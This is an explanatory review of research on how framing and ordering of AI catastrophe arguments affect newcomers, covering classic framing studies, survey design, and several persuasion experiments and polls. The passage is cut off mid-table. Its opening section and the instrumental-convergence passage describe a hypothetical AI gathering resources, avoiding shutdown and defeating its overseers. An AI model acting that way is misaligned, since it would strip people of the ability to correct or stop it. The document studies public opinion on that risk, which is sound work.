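# How the order and framing of AI catastrophe arguments affect people who hear them for the first time

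## What framing and order effects are, and how they are measured

A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to an issue depending on how a speaker presents it or which part of it the speaker stresses. An order effect occurs when people respond differently depending on the order in which they encounter the same messages or questions. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both effects for decades, mostly in the context of diseases, court cases, consumer goods and party politics. Far fewer studies apply the same methods to arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Many people who hear these arguments are newcomers, with little or no earlier exposure to them.

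People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually argue that companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work, and that they may succeed. They add that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues the goals its developers intended, or how to check that it does. A system with other goals would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal, and a capable enough system might defeat the people trying to stop it. Humanity could then die out or permanently lose control of its future. In some versions of the argument, people cause the catastrophe by using AI to build weapons, such as an engineered virus.

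A speaker introducing a newcomer to AI risk can use an extinction message, a present-harm message, or both in either order. An extinction message is the claim that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A present-harm message is about damage that is already occurring or imminent, such as job loss, bias, misinformation or harm to children.

### Framing: the same facts reworded, or different facts stressed

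The best-known demonstration of framing is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group 78 percent chose the gamble, compared with 28 percent in the first, although the two pairs of programmes are arithmetically identical.

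Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, with a minus sign for losses. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so people prefer the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights and holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but the diminishing effect of each further life is enough to produce the pattern.

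The two descriptions may not give the same facts. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might reasonably take it to mean at least 200. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 US adults with scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, people chose the gamble 23.8 percent of the time when the options described gains and 47.5 percent when they described losses. When both options spelled out the good and bad outcomes in full, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent. More than half of the gap therefore depended on what the wording left out. The remaining gap of about ten percentage points is hard to explain except by the words themselves.

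Researchers call two descriptions of the same fact equivalence frames. They also occur outside the laboratory. In an example adapted from *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, a politician can say that 100 families a day lost their homes last year, or that 36,500 did over the whole year. An AI example would be describing the same risk as a 10 percent chance that AI causes extinction or a 90 percent chance that it does not.

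Emphasis frames are looser, because the speaker stresses one aspect of a subject over another and audiences end up with different information. For example, one audience might hear a message about extinction and another a message about present harms. If the two audiences then give different answers, nobody has necessarily been inconsistent, because one has heard a claim that the other has not. An experimenter comparing the messages also cannot easily tell whether the emphasis or the added information caused the difference. Academics commonly use "framing" for both emphasis frames and the kind of frame in the disease problem, and Druckman (2001) observed that the term rarely gets a precise and consistent definition. Most experiments on AI warnings vary emphasis, so the disease problem is a poor guide to the size of effect to expect from them.

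*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, is a better guide. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where participants encountered competing frames. A newcomer who hears one warning about AI will probably soon hear someone dismiss it, so a single-message experiment seems more likely to show the upper limit of framing's effect than its usual size.

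### Primacy and recency

Suppose a newcomer hears about job losses and then about extinction. If the first message affects their final judgement more, psychologists call this a primacy effect. If the last message does, they call it a recency effect. In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". Later experimenters repeatedly found recency effects too, so the useful question became when each effect occurs.

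Whether the first or last argument has more influence depends partly on timing. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes a classic experiment in which Miller and Campbell edited the transcript of a damages case over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. People who heard both sides back to back and judged immediately showed neither a primacy nor a recency effect. Those who judged a week later favored the side they had heard first. When a week separated the two sides and people judged right after the second, they favored the second, presumably because their memory of the first had faded.

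Order effects also depend on how carefully people think about the messages. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) varied both the order of two messages and how much the topic concerned the reader personally. Conditions that encouraged careful thought favoured the earlier message (primacy), and conditions that discouraged it favoured the later one (recency). According to the reference entry *serial position effect*, primacy is also stronger on issues that people know or care about, and recency is more likely on issues that they do not. For people new to AI risk, the unfamiliarity of the subject suggests recency, but the high personal relevance of a claim that their own children might die suggests primacy.

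Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, argue that people interpret later information in light of conclusions they have already drawn, and that revising those conclusions takes more effort than bending the new information to fit. But when the new information plainly contradicts the old, people can judge it more harshly than they would have on its own. In one experiment they review, participants found moderately strong arguments for a traffic construction project more convincing if they first learned that the arguments came from a majority rather than a minority. Information about the messenger (whoever the audience believes a message comes from) made no such difference when it arrived after the arguments. Linne and colleagues add that the judgement that counts is the one a person holds when they stop paying attention, which for a listener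 who leaves after ten minutes is based only on the opening.

Recent experiments find order effects, but not consistently. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,004 US adults, who saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had an AI-written summary at the top, in the middle or not at all, and the summary stressed either benefits or harms. Seeing a summary moved attitudes by about 0.4 of a point on a six-point scale. Placing it at the top instead of the middle added about 0.15 of a point for summaries of benefits and 0.26 for summaries of harms, but only the effect for harms was statistically significant on its own. Some of this effect may come from prominence rather than order, because the top of a page is also its most conspicuous spot.

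In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 participants read a product description, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. They gave their opinion after every stage. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, but the reviews had about the same influence in either position. This is a reason to doubt any general rule that the first message has more influence.

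Asking people for their opinions between arguments can create an order effect. In the three experiments of *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), psychologists gave 1,124 believers in homeopathy two texts, one on individual studies that favour it and one on the scientific consensus that it works no better than placebo. In the third experiment, when participants rated the trustworthiness of the science between the two texts, reading the favourable studies first raised the share who gave up their belief by 18 percentage points compared with the reverse order. Without that rating, the order made no detectable difference. This is probably because people try to be consistent, so those who have just called the science trustworthy find it harder to dismiss the scientific consensus. Asking an audience for their opinions halfway through a talk on AI may have the same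 effect.

### Belief, trust, policy support and mobilisation

A message can work in at least four senses. It can change people's beliefs, such as how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. It can increase their trust in the messenger, or in the message as a source of information. It can increase policy support, meaning approval of a rule such as mandatory safety tests. It can also increase mobilisation, which is willingness to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a legislator, and is distinct from concern.

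People's views on AI extinction risk don't always predict which policies they support. A person may find extinction plausible and still oppose a pause in AI development because they expect other countries to carry on. Another may want strict regulation because of job losses and think the extinction talk absurd. In experiments, too, an effect may appear on one measure but not on others. In the search-page study, Xu and colleagues found that moving the summary to the top shifted attitudes but had no detectable effect on what people intended to do, which policies they backed or how far they trusted the summary.

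Most surveys of mobilisation record what people say they intend to do, and few record what they actually do. Most message tests also measure effects only immediately after the message, and those effects can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system changed people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points when researchers contacted the same people again five to ten months later. In a separate study with a charity appeal, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

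### What each design can show

Random assignment with a control group gives the strongest evidence about cause. Researchers randomly choose who receives the message and who receives nothing, or something irrelevant. This makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so if they differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. To study order, researchers randomise the sequence, so that some people hear about present harms before extinction and others hear about extinction first. No one seems to have run this test on AI arguments yet. A control group that hears neither version is still useful, because without one, researchers could find that one order persuades people more than the other but couldn't tell whether both left people less persuaded than hearing nothing.

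A before-and-after survey without a control group is cheaper but much easier to misread. In an invented example, a charity recruits 200 newcomers for "a study of AI risk", asks whether AI is a serious danger, shows them a five-minute film about extinction and asks again. Agreement rises from 40 to 55 percent. Suppose the charity had also randomly assigned 200 similar people to watch a film about lighthouses, with the same questions before and after, and their agreement had risen from 40 to 50 percent. Their answers shifted because they had noticed what the study was about and guessed what the charity wanted to hear, which is called a demand effect. The extinction film itself would then account for only 5 of the 15 points. With 200 people in each group, a comparison of the two final percentages has a 95 percent margin of about ten points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from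 −5 to +15 points.

The control group only partly solves this problem. Viewers can guess the purpose of a persuasive film more easily than that of a film about lighthouses, and any extra politeness that results is still counted in the 5 points. Researchers can reduce this effect by mixing the AI questions with others, by asking again days later in a survey that looks unrelated, or by offering participants a real petition to sign instead of asking whether they would sign one.

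MaxDiff is a survey method for ranking messages. Respondents see a small set, perhaps four at a time, and pick the most and the least compelling; after many such sets, an analyst can place the whole list on one scale. People find this easier than rating twenty messages out of ten, and it separates messages that would otherwise all score seven. But the scale is relative. Some message must come last, even if every message on the list persuades, and some message must come first, even if none does. Suppose the charity in the example runs a MaxDiff survey on three messages and also tests each of them against the lighthouse film:

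| Film | Say AI is a serious danger, afterwards | Difference from control | MaxDiff rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | 62% | +12 points | 1 |
| Job loss | 59% | +9 points | 2 |
| Extinction | 55% | +5 points | 3 |
| Lighthouses (control) | 50% | – | – |

The extinction message ranks last but, taking the numbers at face value, still moves people towards its conclusion. Backlash occurs when hearing a message moves people away from its conclusion or lowers their trust in its source. To show backlash on belief, the extinction group would have to finish below the control group's 50 percent by more than chance allows. A MaxDiff ranking has no such baseline, so it cannot show backlash.

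Dial tests are focus groups whose members turn a dial to rate a speech or video moment by moment. They can show the sentence at which ratings fall, which a questionnaire at the end cannot, and the discussion afterwards may reveal why. The groups are small, the members can influence one another once they start talking, and a low rating may mean boredom, dislike or fear. Members also have to make a judgement every second, and the homeopathy result gives reason to doubt that a sequence that does well on dials would do equally well with people who simply listen.

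All of these designs leave researchers with choices to make after they collect the data. Someone who measures four outcomes in four subgroups can run sixteen tests. If the message has no effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 percent. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data, so that readers can tell predictions from patterns noticed later. Xu and colleagues registered three predictions about placement, and only the one about attitudes held. The homeopathy comparison with and without the rating in the middle was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the order effect, which the researchers had predicted.

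A Registered Report goes further. Reviewers approve the plan before any data exist, and the journal commits to publishing the outcome either way. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* retested several of Tversky and Kahneman's problems this way. People again avoided risk more often when choosing between gains (84 percent) than between losses (56 percent). The study did not reproduce another well-known finding from the 1981 paper, that people are more willing to make a trip to save $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one. In the new data, 11 percent would make the trip for the cheaper item and 7 percent for the more expensive one, a gap that chance could explain.

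## Long arguments put to newcomers: the 2016 essays and the 2026 Harvard talk

People who warn about AI often do so in essays of several thousand words or hour-long talks. Two studies tried to measure the effect of such long arguments, an experiment on the readers of a blog in 2016 and a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in 2026. People became more worried in both. The researchers reached different conclusions about whether newcomers were affected most, although their data differ less than their conclusions do.

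### Four essays and a placebo

In 2016 Scott Alexander was writing an introduction to AI risk and wanted to know whether existing ones were better than his. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he asked readers to read one essay and answer some questions. He particularly wanted people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid. Participants could stop reading whenever they liked, because he counted holding a reader's attention as part of being persuasive.

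Alexander assigned each reader one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, which was nearly as good as random assignment. Four argued that AI could be catastrophic: *The AI Revolution* from the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by Sean Carroll, asked whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10 percent of readers were fairly sure whose essay they had. Seventy percent said they finished their essay.

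About half of the 3,627 respondents also answered the questions before reading. Alexander didn't pretest the others because he worried that people would remember their first answer and adjust the second to please him. The two halves changed in the same way, so he combined them.

The main question in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, chosen in advance, was how concerned readers were about AI risk overall, from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.5 points. Readers of the four AI essays finished significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the differences between the four could be due to chance. The 0.5-point rise seems to be an average over all readers, including the fifth or so who read the placebo, an essay about simulations. If the placebo had no effect, concern rose by about 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.6 points, among readers of the AI essays.

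The AI essays shifted opinion about as much as newspaper op-eds do on ordinary political subjects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five op-eds and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale. That scale has six steps from end to end and Alexander's had nine, so the op-eds moved readers about 8 percent of the length of their scale and the AI essays moved readers 6 or 7 percent of theirs. AI risk doesn't look unusually hard to argue for, at least to people who volunteer to read a long blog post about it.

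Alexander also asked about the separate steps of the argument, again from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
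| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers already found it fairly plausible that a hostile superintelligence would win. They were more doubtful that human-level AI would arrive this century or that it would improve very fast, but Alexander pointed out that the argument doesn't strictly need either claim. The doubt about human-level AI is dated, since by 2026 a speaker could point to AI systems capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad.

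The essays stressed different steps of the argument, but Alexander found little sign that any essay persuaded readers more on the steps it stressed. He suggested that people who became more convinced overall may have raised all their answers a little. If so, emphasis within a long argument may matter less than a writer would expect, though the data were too noisy to settle this.

A commenter raised a more serious problem. Readers could often tell an AI essay from the placebo, and people may agree more readily with a claim when someone they like is trying to persuade them. Leaving out the pretest doesn't prevent this demand effect, because readers can still give agreeable answers without an earlier score to raise. Alexander replied that he kept hearing from people who couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI risk, so some placebo readers evidently hadn't guessed that theirs was the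 placebo. The commenter also wondered whether a less popular host would get the same result, which is harder to answer because the participants were Alexander's fans.

### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 that summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

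In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience anonymously before and after the talk. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

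Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median went from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, but the size of that jump comes from the width of the ranges. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The pattern depended strongly on how much they had already heard about the subject:

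| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing. That person must have moved up, because the other groups account for only 28 of the 29 rises.

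The groups are small, so the shares are imprecise. Nine of the 15 people with little familiarity moved up, which is compatible with a true share of about 32 to 84 percent. None of the ten experts moved up, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 31 percent, so the experts may be no different from the people who had heard a great deal. The overall trend is better supported than the result for any single group. Across all 89 people, the rank correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38, which would rarely occur by chance.

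People also became more confident in their estimates, with the average rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The increase was largest (0.80) among those with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and weren't just confused. The result is consistent with that, but newcomers who spend an hour with a confident advocate would probably leave more confident whether or not the advocate was right.

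The main weakness is the lack of a control group. The speaker's view was obvious to everyone in the room, so some of the 6 points may be a demand effect. The researchers report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the people with little familiarity, because all nine who changed their answer moved up, and the chance of nine fair coins all landing heads is 1 in 512. This makes it very unlikely that people were changing their answers at random, but it is no evidence against politeness, because polite people would move up too.

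The audience was also far from typical, since attendees had chosen to come out on a weekday evening for a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the risk at around 50 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, although their question didn't ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Of the attendees, 93 percent already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The talk may show how hearing the full case affects people who are already worried, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have come.

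About 180 people attended, so the matched sample covers only about half of them. Forty answered beforehand but not afterwards, and they may include people who got bored or annoyed and left. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and his co-author was the event's moderator. They list most of these limitations, and the counts are simple enough to take at face value. Their stake in the result shows more in their abstract, where the first result they give is the median of 70 percent after the event. That is the most dramatic number available, and it mostly reflects who attended.

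### Do newcomers move most?

Kestin and Soares concluded that an event like theirs is most likely to shift newcomers' views. Alexander had concluded that readers with little familiarity changed their minds no more than better-informed ones. However, the 38 percent of his readers with only "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for the whole sample. He judged the difference too small to mean much, given the smaller group. But this comparison understates the difference because the whole sample includes those same readers. The other 62 percent rose by (0.5 − 0.38 × 0.8) ÷ 0.62, or about 0.3 points. The figures are rounded and noisy, but taken at face value they imply that the less familiar readers moved more than twice as far as the rest. Both studies therefore suggest that less familiar people shift more, though the shift varied more with familiarity at Harvard.

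Several things could make it steeper. One is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. A person who had just learned a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known little, and someone who had learned nothing new might rate themselves an expert. This would produce some of the pattern even if people's real familiarity made no difference. Asking before the event would have avoided the problem.

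The two groups of newcomers also started from different views. Alexander's readers who knew less about the subject began less concerned than his other readers, and some were presumably the sceptics he had invited. At Harvard, people with little familiarity began with much the same estimates as everyone else. They were already worried but hadn't yet heard the argument in detail, and newcomers like that may be the easiest to persuade. By the end they gave higher estimates than the people who knew the subject best. The well-informed may have known of replies that the newcomers hadn't met, or they may have stopped changing their minds, and a survey taken the same evening can't distinguish between these explanations.

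People who already know an argument also move less because they have heard it before, so an experiment on them measures the effect of hearing it again. In *Diverse Pre-Treatment Effects in Survey Experiments*, Linos and Twist (2018) found that earlier media coverage can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate a frame's true effect. Clear information was more likely than unclear information to bias the estimate. A small shift among Alexander's regular readers is therefore poor evidence that the argument is weak, since many of them may have changed their minds years earlier.

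People who already know the debate don't seem to change their minds much when they hear more argument. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly forecasters with outstanding records, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had received from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so outside events explain part of the fall. Each side could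 summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

An audience of machine-learning engineers may include many people who are new to arguments about AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, most of them academic researchers. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", an AI's tendency to gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever its goal, or had heard the term and knew nothing more. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that communication should start with the basic concepts. That may be right, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because worried people have more reason to learn them.

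An introduction written for newcomers can put off other readers. Cantor's essay described an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and assumed the reader would object that an intelligent machine would see how stupid this was. One of Alexander's readers wrote that she gave up at that point, because she had never thought any such thing and felt patronised. Cantor answered that he had expected most readers to hold that objection. The essay may have suited readers who did and still seemed patronising to those who did not.

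### Shorter messages and weaker measures

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to humanity, tested the news articles and videos through which many people first hear the argument. Its *Paper Summary* (2023) describes how Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch people for ten surveys of 50 people each. Each person answered questions, read or watched one item, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings or a short Vox explainer, and answered again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

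That is almost the same rise as at Harvard, from a much lower and more ordinary starting point. It has the same weakness, the lack of a control group. Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause extinction, and 40 percent on average ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind, so this measure probably reflects memory as much as belief. Videos beat articles by 4.8 points on average, but they differed in much besides format, including who was speaking, so this doesn't show that video persuades better than text.

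In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* repeated the exercise with seven news items and 350 Americans. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item, which is more than Alexander's half-point rise. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and not for an essay on AI risk, so more of them were probably newcomers. They had also all answered the same questions minutes earlier.

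People who have never heard the argument are becoming harder to find. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Without prompting, 7 percent named AI in December 2022, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in a 2026 survey. The group warns that the measure is rough and that the 34 percent means little by itself. Someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic may also have heard about the risk from AI. Still, a test from 2022 probably reached more people who had never heard the argument than the same test would now.

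Longer articles tended to have larger effects in the Observatory's data, with clear exceptions, but the articles also differed in content and outlet. Cantor noted that his essay was about a fifth of the length of the others in Alexander's experiment and only slightly less persuasive. Better evidence comes from conversations about British policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that an AI system limited to replies of about 50 words at human writing speed moved people 4.2 percentage points less than the same kind of system without those limits. More information in the same conversation seems to persuade more. But a short text can still be quite persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that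 the message alone moved people by about 7 points.

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reported what looks like a far larger effect in even less time. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk, and they spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Only 33 percent had raised their estimates after an hour at Harvard.

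Most of the contrast probably comes from the questions. Kestin and Soares measured people's views before and after. Wilson asked only afterwards, "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", and offered three degrees of "more concerned", one "no change" and one "less concerned". A reader who has been worried about AI for years may well tick "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned".

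Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, call this response substitution, in which people answer a question about change by reporting their current opinion. Their opening example is a 2017 Alabama poll that asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. In the poll, 29 percent said more likely. Most of them must have meant that they supported him anyway, not that the allegations had won them over.

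Graham and Coppock compared such answers with the results of randomised experiments. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. When people were instead asked for their current opinion and then what it would have been without the information, 3 of 20 were wrong. Letting people state their opinion before asking them about change also reduced the exaggeration.

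So we can't read Wilson's 79 percent as the share of people he persuaded, though he may have persuaded some. Self-reports can reveal small shifts, such as from 45 to 55 percent, that don't show up in the Harvard ranges. But 20 of his 100 participants were friends and family, who had their own reasons to be encouraging. Wilson also interprets an effect size of 0.228 as a moderate impact of the texts on concern, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and the differences could be due to chance. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of instrumental goals scored lowest, which might be worth testing on a larger sample.

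### How long the effect lasts

Alexander asked his readers to come back after a month, and 2,347 did. The average had risen by 0.5 points and then fallen by about 0.2, so about two thirds of the effect remained. Readers of each AI essay were still significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. The effect of Cantor's essay faded more than that of the others, which Alexander attributed to noise. The results for people with little familiarity looked broadly similar but were harder to interpret because there were fewer of them. More than a third of the original respondents didn't return, and if the essays had put some of them off the subject, the follow-up would overstate the lasting effect.

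Two thirds is a large share of the effect to remain, compared with studies on other subjects. In the op-ed experiments, about half of the gap between readers and the control group had closed after ten days (World Economic Forum, 2018), and the rest changed little up to day 30. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, far less remained after five to ten months. Alexander's readers may have retained more because they followed a blog that discussed AI and kept encountering the same ideas.

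Neither Kestin and Soares nor the Observatory followed up with people later. If the Harvard newcomers kept between a third and two thirds of their 12-point rise, they would have been 4 to 8 points above their starting estimates a month later. This is a guess based on other audiences, and it assumes that the 12-point rise was real.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives three explanations for why such effects fade: demand effects may wear off once the survey is over, people may forget the information, or they may encounter opposing arguments. The op-eds' effects dropped quickly and then levelled off, which fits the first explanation well, though rapid forgetting would look similar. Opposing arguments may matter more for AI risk, where dismissals are common. Alexander hoped to separate politeness from persuasion by asking readers again after a year, when they would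 have forgotten which essay they had read, but two of them replied that they would remember.

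## One argument, with and without its counterarguments: the 2024 AI Impacts polls

Newcomers often meet the objections to an argument about AI soon after the argument itself, sometimes on the same page. In 2024, the researchers Katja Grace and Nathan Young found out by accident how much this might matter. They had compiled a list of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they polled the public to see whether the arguments they thought weakest would persuade anyone. In the first poll, people who changed their estimate of the danger after reading an argument mostly lowered it, though they often called the argument fairly compelling.

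Grace and Young published the list and the polls through AI Impacts, a group best known for surveying AI researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the group's funders have included organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its worry about AI, and some researchers thought the group's largest survey leaned towards alarm. The poll results don't help anyone who wants to spread that worry, so haste is a greater concern here than this kind of bias. Grace called the polls "small and scrappy" and said she hadn't checked the analysis carefully.

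### A result that reversed

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

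The arguments were only a few lines long. One of them, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, compares AI to a second species. Humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so a new "species" with greater abilities would dominate humans, and AI will in effect be such a species. The list includes three objections, without replies: human dominance may owe more to culture than to individual intelligence, elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them, and powerful countries don't usually wipe out weaker ones.

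Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments under their argument, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Grace and Young suspected that the counterarguments had lowered the estimates and removed them from the second and fourth polls, and estimates then rose overall. In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who read a real argument.

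A sign test measures how easily chance could produce such splits. It leaves out people who didn't move and treats everyone else as a coin toss, equally likely to go up or down. In 28 tosses, the probability of seven heads or fewer is 0.63 percent. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 1.3 percent, so the fall is unlikely to be luck.

The evidence for a rise in the main poll is weaker. Twenty percent of 500 is 100 people and 15 percent is 75, which makes 175 coin tosses. Chance alone would give 87.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √175 ÷ 2, or 6.6. The observed 100 is 12.5 above that average, or 12 after the usual correction of half a toss. That is 1.8 standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Because the published percentages are rounded, the exact probability could be anywhere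 from about 3 to 13 percent.

The sign test also doesn't measure how far people moved. If those who moved down fell by 10 points on average, those who moved up must have risen by about 14 to produce an overall rise of 1.3. A few large jumps could therefore account for much of the average rise.

The best evidence that the counterarguments mattered comes from comparing the polls. Among people who changed their estimate, 75 percent lowered it when they saw counterarguments, compared with 43 percent when they didn't. Chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 300 times. But Grace and Young used the two versions of the text in separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to them within one poll, so something else may also have changed. Seventy percent of people who saw counterarguments changed their estimate, twice the share in the main poll. A different mix of answer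 formats could explain some of that increase, but it wouldn't obviously explain why most of the changes were downward.

The position of the objections may also have mattered. They came below the argument, so people read them just before answering again, and on an unfamiliar subject the last message may have more influence. Without a version that put the objections first, the polls can't separate the effect of reading objections from the effect of reading them last.

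Someone who starts with a vague sense that AI is dangerous, and then learns that the case rests on a loose analogy with three apparent flaws, has a decent reason to become less worried. They may be wrong, because good replies exist that they haven't seen, but their reasoning isn't at fault. So it needn't be embarrassing that a few counterarguments could reverse the result, though one commenter on the blog found it so.

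### The argument about music

One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for how much it raised their estimates.

| Argument | In brief | Effect on estimates |
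|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people impose a future that others would find catastrophic | Top group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | Top group |
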